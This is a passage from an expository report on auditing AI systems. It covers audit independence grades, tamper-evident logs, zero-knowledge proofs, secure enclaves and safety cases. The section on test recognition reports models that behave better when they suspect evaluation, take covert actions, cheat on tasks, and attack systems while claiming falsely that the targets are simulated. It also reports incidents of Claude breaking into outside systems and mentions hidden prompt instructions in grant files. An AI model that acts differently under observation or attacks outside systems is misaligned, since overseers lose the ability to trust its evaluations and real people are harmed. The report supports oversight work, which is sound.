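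To assign the grades, the auditor lists the agent's tools and permissions, traces who pays and instructs each party, and compares the technology on both sides. If either side won't disclose its technology, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1. The auditor then grades every record that the opinion depends on, and the lowest of these grades becomes the evidence grade. After further tests of the agent's behaviour, a named person signs the opinion, and the report includes all three grades.

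Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent that checks invoices against orders and deliveries. A company's internal audit team (grade 1) repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family (grade 0), using logs that the provider can alter (grade 1). The overall grade is 0, the lowest of the three. If the company instead hires an outside firm (grade 2) that uses another supplier's model and a fixed set of matching rules (grade 3), with records from attested hardware (grade 3), the overall grade is 2.

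Shared technology matters because two similar agents tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and ρ measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Then

Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two agents each miss 10 per cent of faults (p = 0.1), both will miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, and 10 per cent of the time when they always miss the same ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, the two agents would both miss about 5 per cent of faults. The judges were scoring text, so the correlation may differ for audits.

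The protocol's estimates of how many faults different audits would catch are based on assumed numbers, not measurements. In these estimates, an internal team with a different supplier's technology and attested records catches and reports 52 per cent of the hardest faults that the agent missed, compared with 9 per cent for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. Different technology therefore appears to be worth more than an outside auditor, but this depends on the assumption that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. If pressure from managers cut that to 10 per cent, the team's figure would also fall to about 9 per cent.

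By the same estimates, the figure for an audit graded 2, 2 and 2 is 46 per cent, so the internal team does better despite its overall grade of 1. The overall grade is therefore a rough guide at best, and readers need all three grades.

### Audit trails

An agent's audit trail records details such as which model version ran, which tools it used, what it sent and who approved it. A hash chain makes later edits to this record visible, because changing an entry changes its hash and every hash after it.

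Linking each log entry to the previous one with a hash exposes an edit that leaves the later hashes unchanged, but a company that controls the whole log can alter the third entry and recalculate the rest. To guard against this, the company can regularly send its latest hash to an outside witness. If the witness received the tenth hash at noon and the company rewrites the third entry that night, the new tenth hash won't match. Larger logs use a tree of hashes, which lets an auditor confirm that one entry among a million is present by checking about 20 hashes. Witnesses can also compare the hashes they receive to catch a company that shows different people different versions of the log.

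The evidence grades in Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol depend on who could still tamper with a record unnoticed.

| Evidence grade | Record | Tampering that can go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Any tampering, including by the agent |
| 1 | A log under the control of the agent's operator or provider | Changes by the operator, the provider or the company hosting the agent |
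| 2 | Signed entries, with checkpoints held by an outside witness | False entries that the provider creates before the checkpoint |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested hardware | Tampering by someone who has broken the hardware's security |

As the email case showed, a hash chain protects only the entries in it, so an intact record can still be incomplete. An entry can also cover less than it seems to. One company that monitors web pages for changes found 74 addresses where its software had stopped reading at a fixed limit of about eight megabytes. The hashes were correct, but they covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excluded. Without that statement, an auditor can't draw conclusions from the record about anything beyond the part observed.

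Someone searching a complete archive may also look in the wrong part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The company reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The larger scan is much better evidence than the first search, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that its first pass flagged, and might overlook the same things as the models it was checking.

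### The logging duty in Article 12

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may pose a risk, and help developers and users monitor how it works. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the article doesn't require the logs to reveal tampering. So a log that the operator can rewrite, which would earn an evidence grade of 1, could satisfy it. Like Article 10, Article 12 won't apply before December 2027.

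British guidance has a similar gap. A toolkit the government published in September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logs that make a system auditable. A public body could follow both recommendations and still choose testers who use the same model as the system and keep logs that its own staff can edit.

### When a model recognises the test

A developer who knows what a test contains can make a system look fairer than it is. Recent models also often recognise tests for themselves, which adds another difficulty. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor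 AI systems are weakening.

In the worst case, a clean result from a model that can recognise tests is almost worthless. As with the medical chatbot, 1,000 independent tests without a failure would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspects a test in 950 of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions is about 6 per cent.

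Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour this much. Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote before acting. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment in which models were told that they were in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on one task fell from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

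Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in OpenAI's tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for test recognition and has to measure its effect on each model.

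Bad behaviour in a test is evidence of a problem even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

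### Getting evidence the company did not choose

Unannounced sampling makes it harder for a company to prepare for an audit. The auditor picks real decisions at random, at a time the company can't predict. If 1 per cent of a system's decisions are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling past decisions also avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested, because the model made them while doing real work. But the auditor needs a complete list to sample from, and checking that it is complete may mean comparing the company's log with records that someone else keeps, such as a bank's list of payments.

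Independent data prevents the company from choosing easy cases. An auditor can write new questions, or collect a separate measure of the outcome, as the researchers did when they compared the health algorithm's scores with patients' blood tests. But once the auditor sends new questions to a model on the company's servers, the company may have a copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists protecting the integrity of evaluation data among the field's unsolved technical problems. The auditor's questions may also resemble real use less closely than the company's do.

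Evidence from real use addresses that weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during use as a source of evidence separate from fixed tests, alongside simulated deployment and audits that search for failures. But real use may include few of the rare situations that matter most, and monitoring may detect a harm only after it has happened. The company also holds the records, which contain its users' private conversations. Outsiders can't repeat Hsu and Arnesen's comparison without access to such records, and Reuel and colleagues list outside access to user logs as another open problem.

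White-box access can help when an auditor has to rely on tests. Some developers can suppress the internal signals associated with a model suspecting that it is being tested, then see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's own staff. It has an interest in getting that access because it evaluates models for the leading AI companies. But the o3 experiment supports its case, because the experiment involved editing the model's reasoning, which black-box access would not have allowed.

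The tools are useful to the public only if someone reports the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of whether this made those choices better or worse.

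## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware in audits

Companies often refuse auditors deeper access because it could expose a model's weights or training data. A company can instead use cryptography to prove a fact about a model while keeping the model secret. Secure hardware can provide similar evidence, usually with less extra computation, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the hardware's maker.

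### Committing to a secret model

The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short code derived from them. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, so that the company can't later produce different weights that match it (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, *FairProof*, 2024). A hash of the weights together with a secret random number can serve as the commitment.

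Next, the company runs an agreed computation on the committed weights and issues a zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct. Anyone who checks the proof learns nothing about the weights beyond the result. If the result is false, the company has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

The proof can be checked without repeating the computation. The company's software breaks the computation into small steps and writes each one as a set of conditions. For example, to prove that c is the larger of a and b, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) requires that (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. The equation makes c equal to one of the two numbers, and the other conditions rule out the smaller one. When b = 0, c is the ReLU function of a. The software then encodes all the steps as polynomials.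 Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a test at one random point from a vast range is almost certain to expose a false step.

### "This committed model scored 91% on this test set"

Suppose a company makes a claim about how an image classifier performs on a public set of 1,000 labelled images. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove the claim with a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check later without contacting the company.

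The company converts the model into the kind of conditions described above. It runs the model on all 1,000 images and generates a proof for each answer. Every proof includes the hash of the weights, so an outsider can confirm that the same model gave all the answers. A final proof shows that the 1,000 proofs are valid and that 910 of the answers match the labels.

The company could skip the final combined proof and publish the separate answers with their proofs. This takes less computation and lets outsiders calculate the accuracy for each group of people shown, which can differ from the overall 91 per cent. Some companies will still prefer the combined proof, because competitors could use the separate answers to train a copy of the model. An auditor who accepts a combined proof should therefore specify beforehand which group accuracy figures it must include.

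Customers also want to know whether the model that scored 91 per cent is the one answering them. For any answer it serves, the company can prove that the model with the same hash gives that answer. Generating the proof is slow, so South and colleagues suggest sending the answer immediately and proving it later, or only when a customer or auditor challenges it. If a different model gives 5 per cent of the answers, 60 random challenges have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the company fails a challenge only if the committed model would have answered differently. If the substitute gives the same answer nine times out of ten, it takes about 600 challenges to have the same chance of catching it.

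### Proofs about training and fairness

ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, also covers training. The company commits to its training data, trains the model and proves that the committed weights came from training on those data. An outsider can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the company publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

A photographer could use ZKAudit to check whether any training image closely resembles their own. This audit cost $108 for a training set of 1,020 flower photographs. An auditor could also check whether a recommender system was suppressing a film by estimating the film's rank to within five percentage points for $0.42, or within one point for $10.59. These prices exclude the proof of training, which cost $282 or more for models close to their normal accuracy. The models were small. The proofs reveal the models' architecture,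 and ZKAudit can't prevent a company from manipulating its data before committing to it.

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter language model, but that time is for a challenge of 512 tokens, not every step of a training run.

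FairProof, from Yadav and colleagues, gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness. It proves that the decision would be the same for a person of any race or sex whose other details fall within a stated distance of the customer's. This is a robustness proof in which the distance ignores sensitive attributes. If the distance is small, the certificate doesn't cover an applicant from another group whose postcode or work history is very different.

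*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) instead has the company prove group fairness over the questions that customers actually sent. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to their question, so the company can't change it later. The auditor then picks a random sample of answered questions, and the company proves that the committed model gave those answers and that the gap between groups is below a limit. The company therefore can't pass by choosing easy test cases, and it has only a small chance of passing if it serves a different model. The slow proofs come later, so the customer waits only 0.23 seconds for an answer. But every question has to include the customer's group, which many companies don't record.

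*FairZK* (2025) avoids the need for a dataset by calculating a limit on unfairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs.

### How fast the costs have fallen

In 2024, South and colleagues took 46 minutes to generate a cryptographic proof for one token of a tiny language model's output. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token test answers one after another would take 32 days.

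Two systems published in November 2026 handle far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a language model and prove that the model produced a given response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the second system and compares the two.

| Work | What the proof covers | Largest model of this kind | Time to prove |
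|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | One token | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes |
| Yadav and colleagues, 2024 | One customer's fairness certificate | About 130 parameters | 1 to 4 minutes |
| Franzese and colleagues, 2024 | Group fairness over answered questions | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per question checked |
| *FairZK*, 2025 | A limit on unfairness | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
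| Solberg, 2026 | A whole reply | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The token that follows a 1,024-token text | 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |

The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differed, but FlashProve's model has 1.6 million times as many parameters as the language model in the 2024 test. One graphics processor could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling the 1,024 tokens, in about two and a half hours. Such proofs are therefore no longer out of reach for an audit that asks a limited number of questions of a model with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months earlier, in April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) described them as "computationally prohibitive" for models of that size.

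Proofs still take far more computation than the answers they verify. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A company that proved one in every 1,000 answers at 95 times the usual computation would add less than a tenth to its computing bill, but few companies could afford to prove every answer.

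The two systems also suit different claims. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it checks only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Sable checks every token of a reply, including sampling, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore better suited to models with public weights, where a customer wants to know whether a hosting company ran the model it advertised.

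Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between runs, and prove facts about that version. On one set of texts, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A company that proves its score with the whole-number version therefore has to serve that version too.

### Running the audit in an enclave

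A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The hardware produces an attestation that includes hashes of the software the enclave loaded, and signs it with a key that nobody can extract from the hardware.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for audits in which the company won't share its weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. After both parties check this attestation, the company uploads its encrypted weights and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result. A second attestation, recorded in a public log, links that result to hashes of the model, code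 and questions.

To serve customers, the company loads the model into another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed record that links the question, the answer, the model and its audit result. This gives the customer evidence that the audited model produced the reply, which a proof about the test alone can't provide.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this with an eight-billion-parameter language model. Running it in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor. Much of the difference arose because the enclave had no graphics processor. Running the model on the enclave's kind of processor, but without an enclave, cost $2.61. They expect secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

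The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the experiment used a compressed version. It scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the full model, with more room for context, scored 58.9 per cent. The difference matters because the protocol allows a company to audit a compressed model and serve the full one. An attestation can establish that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that both would get the same score.

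### An enclave for judging grant applications

Bicakci applies the enclave approach to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. But an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency followed its own procedure.

The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt and software. For each proposal, the enclave produces a signed record containing the model's report and hashes of the inputs. An outsider with this record, the published list and the chip maker's certificates can make five checks.

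| What an outsider can verify | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| A genuine enclave signed the attestation | The chip may have a security flaw |
| The enclave loaded the approved model, rubric and prompt | The rubric may favour a certain style of proposal |
| Nobody changed the report after the enclave produced it | The report may judge the science badly |
| The original file in the record is the one the applicant submitted | Software outside the enclave may have removed part of it before the model read it |
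| A trusted service dated the record before any appeal | The agency may have run the proposal several times and kept one report |

The agency has a reason to alter files because an applicant might hide instructions to the model in invisible text. The record contains hashes of the file before and after cleaning, so an auditor with the original can repeat the cleaning and compare the hashes. Detecting repeated runs would require another safeguard, such as an outside log of every run. Bicakci also recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. People make the final funding decision, and the five checks don't cover how they reach it.

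### Whom one has to trust

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, writes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Customers no longer have to take the AI company's word, but they do have to trust the chip maker and whoever checks the attestations. Researchers have compromised enclaves in several ways, and checkers can reject a flawed enclave only if someone has reported the flaw. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. An attacker would then have to break every maker's enclave to forge matching results, but only one to steal the weights.

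A customer may also have a valid attestation for the software around a model but no evidence about the model itself. Sokolov tested a protocol on an emulated security chip, and the protocol detected a simulated change of model, an out-of-date attestation and a forged record. But it can detect a change of model only if the system measures the weights when it loads them, which not all systems do.

Zero-knowledge proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions and on software without serious bugs, but not on a chip maker. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol correct in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. Some proof systems also need a one-time setup that is secure only if at least one participant was honest. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use a setup that had more than 75 participants.

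*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence people may want to recheck later without trusting hardware. It recommends proving only a sample of decisions when they arrive in a constant stream, and using enclaves when everyone trusts the hardware's maker. Full proofs now require fewer resources and are practical for larger models, but the reasons for this advice haven't changed.

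### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof of the 91 per cent claim establishes that the committed weights give answers matching the labels on 910 of these 1,000 images. The labels may be wrong, and the images may be unlike those that users send. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that knows the test data beforehand can pass with a model that does far worse on fresh data from the same source.

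Their remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. To certify an accuracy of 91 per cent, the auditor could draw 10,000 cases and pass any model that gets at least 89 per cent of them right. A model whose true accuracy is 91 per cent or more would then fail less than once in 1,000 audits, and one whose true accuracy is below 87 per cent would pass just as rarely. With 40,000 cases and a pass mark of 90 per cent, the lower threshold rises from 87 to 89 per cent. The auditor needs new cases for the next audit, because the company has now seen the old ones. The guarantee covers only the population the auditor sampled.

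Proving that a system got a certain score cannot show that the score measures the right thing. South and colleagues acknowledge that their attestations are "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, the maker of the health algorithm could have proved how well the algorithm predicted costs, but not that cost was a good measure of need.

Showing that customers get the committed model requires separate evidence about the answers they receive. Random challenges, OATH's audit or an enclave that checks the model's hash can provide this evidence.

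### Whether secrecy was the obstacle

Franzese and colleagues argue that companies will never accept fairness audits that expose their models, and that sharing training data can be illegal in fields such as medicine. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can answer an agreed question without exposing its model or data. If such proofs are affordable, a company can no longer cite secrecy to avoid showing that its system meets a metric. Critics and defenders can then argue about whether the metric is fair and the population is the right one, as they did over COMPAS after both sides' statistics turned out to be broadly right.

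This is a good argument for demanding proofs, but it applies only to questions that somebody has thought to ask. With ZKAudit, an outsider could request the kind of comparison with medical records that exposed the health algorithm, but only if the company agreed to run it and the records were available. Auditors can learn what to ask from documents and staff, so proofs are a poor substitute for access to them.

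Companies also withhold results for reasons other than secrecy. Some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them, even though an impact ratio reveals nothing useful about a model's weights. Better cryptography would not have changed their minds, but a regulator that could compel publication might use cryptography to stop them from falsifying the figures.

The grant design hides the rubric, which people are likely to dispute. A rejected applicant can verify that the agency used the approved rubric but can't read it, so they can't object that it undervalues, say, fieldwork. The agency has a good reason to hide it, since applicants would otherwise tailor their applications to the model. But an independent body, such as an appeals board, then has to read the rubric and judge it on the applicants' behalf.

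## Assurance cases that join proofs to other evidence

An assurance case is a documented argument that links a main claim, through smaller claims, to evidence. If the main claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Suppose the main claim is that an agency scored proposals fairly. The evidence might include a proof that the agency used its approved rubric and an appeals board's opinion that the rubric is reasonable. Neither is enough on its own, so the assurance case sets out how far the two together support the claim.

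*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. Aviation, offshore oil and defence followed. Safety cases suit fields where no regulator could write a rule for every design. The regulator instead sets a goal, and the company must argue that its design meets it. These arguments can run to many volumes, so engineers developed notations that make gaps easier to see.

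Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) came from Adelard, a British consultancy that worked on nuclear and defence software. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is anything a reader can inspect, such as a proof, a test result or a record. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a claim.

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with the aerospace industry in the 1990s. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and a piece of evidence is called a "solution". A "strategy" explains how the writer divided a goal into smaller ones. Context and assumptions have their own boxes in the diagram, so a reader can see when several goals depend on the same assumption.

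Assurance cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader of such a case can see which tests the developer ran, but not why passing them would rule out an attack.

### A small case for a triage tool

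Suppose an emergency department uses a triage tool that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs, then marks the patient "urgent" or "can wait". The hospital claims that the tool treats patient groups fairly. A full assurance case would cover age, sex, ethnicity and disability, but this example only compares patients who need an interpreter with those who don't, for one version of the tool in one department over one year.

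The argument is that the tool treats the two groups fairly if it meets a suitable metric in tests, the tests resemble actual use, and patients can get mistakes corrected.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Status | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of metric: the error to compare is marking an urgent patient "can wait", and the two groups' rates may differ by at most 4 percentage points | Minutes of meetings with patients, interpreters and nurses, with reasons for rejecting other metrics | Judged | A serious harm that the metric leaves out, such as longer waits for patients correctly marked urgent |
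| Test results: changing the "needs interpreter" field alone never changes the tool's answer | A solver's proof for all permitted inputs | Proved | Two inputs that differ only in that field and get different answers |
| Test results: the tool stays within the limit | It missed 60 of 1,000 urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter and 70 of 1,000 who did | Measured | A larger or better-labelled test with a gap above 4 points |
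| Match with deployment: the test patients resemble those the tool meets | Comparison of ages, symptoms and arrival times, and a monthly count of missed patients | Measured, then judged | A kind of patient whom the test left out and the tool often misses |
| Complaint and correction: patients can report errors and get them fixed | Complaint records, and trial complaints made through interpreters | Measured, then judged | A trial complaint that nobody answers, or a confirmed fault that nobody fixes |

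The proof rules out only one fault, though it does so for every possible patient. Nurses may write shorter notes when they speak through an interpreter, and the tool might treat short notes as a sign of mild illness. The proof would still be correct, but the test could reveal this problem because it compares error rates. The rates were 6 and 7 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 3 percentage points, which is within the limit.

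The test cases may not represent all the patients the tool will assess. Suppose the hospital collected them all by day, when interpreters work on site, but uses telephone interpreters at night. If a third of the urgent patients who need an interpreter arrive at night, and the tool misses 19 per cent of them, it misses 11 per cent of the group overall instead of 7. With the other group still at 6 per cent, the gap grows from 1 point to 5. The hospital can no longer support its main claim, even though the proof and the test count are both correct.

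The complaints procedure exists because a tool that stays within the limit may still tell 70 of every 1,000 urgent patients who need an interpreter to wait.

### Fairness across a system's lifecycle

In *Fair by design*, Kaas and colleagues argue that work on a fairness case should begin long before there is a tool to test. They say developers who check fairness only around release tend to treat the symptoms of unfairness with statistical fixes. Their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, comes with open-source software for building cases. It divides a system's life into 12 stages across three phases (project design, model development and deployment) and suggests fairness claims for each.

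They apply it to the tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. In the design phase, the case needs evidence that an appropriately diverse team planned the project. Such a team might foresee, for instance, that clinicians could lose skills by relying on the tool.

Several choices in the development phase need defending. The developers started with 476,000 patient records and used 42,000 of them for training and testing. They filled in missing values with the average from other patients. If one group's records lacked weight measurements more often than another's, this averaging would make its members look more average than they were and could hide their risk. The developers chose types of model that were already common in diabetes research, and took their two performance measures, neither of which compares groups, from the default settings of a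 software package. Kaas and colleagues see nothing inherently unfair in using defaults, but they want the assurance case to include the reasons for using them.

For deployment, they ask whether a clinician should treat the tool's prediction like the opinion of a junior or a senior colleague, and what happens to a clinician who disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong. Monitoring is also difficult because clinicians, who are closest to the tool, may not have access to its overall performance, and checking it takes attention away from patients. A hospital that asks them to monitor it would have to show that this is fair, perhaps by relieving them of other duties.

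Much of the difficulty is that the method calls for an appropriate team, appropriate data cleaning and appropriate documentation, and people can disagree about what counts as appropriate. Kaas and colleagues describe their list of claims as a proof of concept. The example shows that a lifecycle case can uncover choices that nobody had justified. It doesn't include a finished case with results for each patient group, so it can't show whether the method makes tools fairer.

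### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

A reader who is fairly sure of each part of a case still has to decide how sure to be of the whole. One tempting method is to multiply the confidence levels for the parts. If reviewers are 90 per cent sure of each of the triage tool's four subclaims, this gives 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, for the whole case.

That would be right if the subclaims were independent, but all four depend on doctors' later records of which patients needed urgent care. The metric uses those records to define an error, the test and the monthly monitoring use them to count errors, and staff consult them when a patient complains. If doctors overlook serious illness in patients they can't talk to directly, all four subclaims fail together.

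If the records are the reviewers' only source of doubt, the chance that all four subclaims are true is 90 per cent, and multiplying counts the same doubt four times. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and leave this doubt out. If they assume the records are correct and are 98 per cent sure of each subclaim on that basis, multiplying gives 92 per cent. Allowing for a 10 per cent chance that the records are wrong reduces this to 83 per cent.

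If four subclaims are each 90 per cent likely and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that all four are true lies between 60 and 90 per cent. Even this range doesn't allow for a subclaim that the writers forgot to include. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed more elaborate methods of calculating confidence in assurance cases and showed that these could also give implausible results.

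### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, puts less weight on such numbers and more on a deliberate search for doubts. Each doubt, called a defeater, may concern a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The people writing the case add each defeater to it and investigate. If they can answer the defeater, they keep it there with the answer so that later readers can check both. If they can't, they have to change the system, weaken the claim or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They should stop searching only when nobody can find another doubt that would change the decision.

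Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to follow with certainty from its premises wherever possible. Any uncertainty then lies in a stated premise, where a reviewer can find it. Evidence for a claim should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

A search for defeaters might expose a gap in the triage case. Like the judges who receive risk scores, nurses may overrule the tool more often for one group, such as patients who need an interpreter. Suppose the department's records show that, among urgent patients the tool correctly flagged, nurses change the rating to "can wait" for 2 per cent in one group and 8 per cent in the other. Unless nurses also catch some of the urgent patients the tool missed, the share of urgent patients left waiting rises to about 8 per cent in the first group and 14 per cent in the second. Every subclaim in the table could still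 be true. The hospital would have to restrict its claim to the tool's own advice, or change how nurses use the tool and add a subclaim about overruling.

### The Nimrod Review

People who write an assurance case usually know what it is supposed to conclude. Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, argued in 2011 that this encourages confirmation bias, because writers told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have analysts try to show that it is unsafe.

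Britain's Nimrod Review is the best-known evidence for this criticism. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, reported in 2009 that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. About 40 per cent of the hazards listed in the safety case were still open. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

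One accident can show how badly a safety case fails when its writers take the conclusion for granted, but not how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave still thought the method worth keeping. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases" to direct attention to danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later rejected the idea.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct the bias. Reviewers can challenge a written argument one step at a time, which is harder to do with a set of test results. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. The reply is convincing only if reviewers have the time and access to look for faults, and can refuse approval without suffering for it.

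### Safety cases at AI companies in 2026

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage developers of the most capable AI models to produce safety cases and share them. Feakins and colleagues report that by early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and AISI had supported research on safety case templates.

Feakins and colleagues find much of this work too narrow because it tends to treat a model as safe to release when tests at the end of development find nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety. Some AI researchers object that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose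 of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that a case written only to confirm a decision is "paper safety".

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea earlier, to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models develop new and complex behaviour.

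According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin a plan to pause every affected run. This resembles the use of defeaters in Assurance 2.0, although the company is still putting the guidelines into practice.

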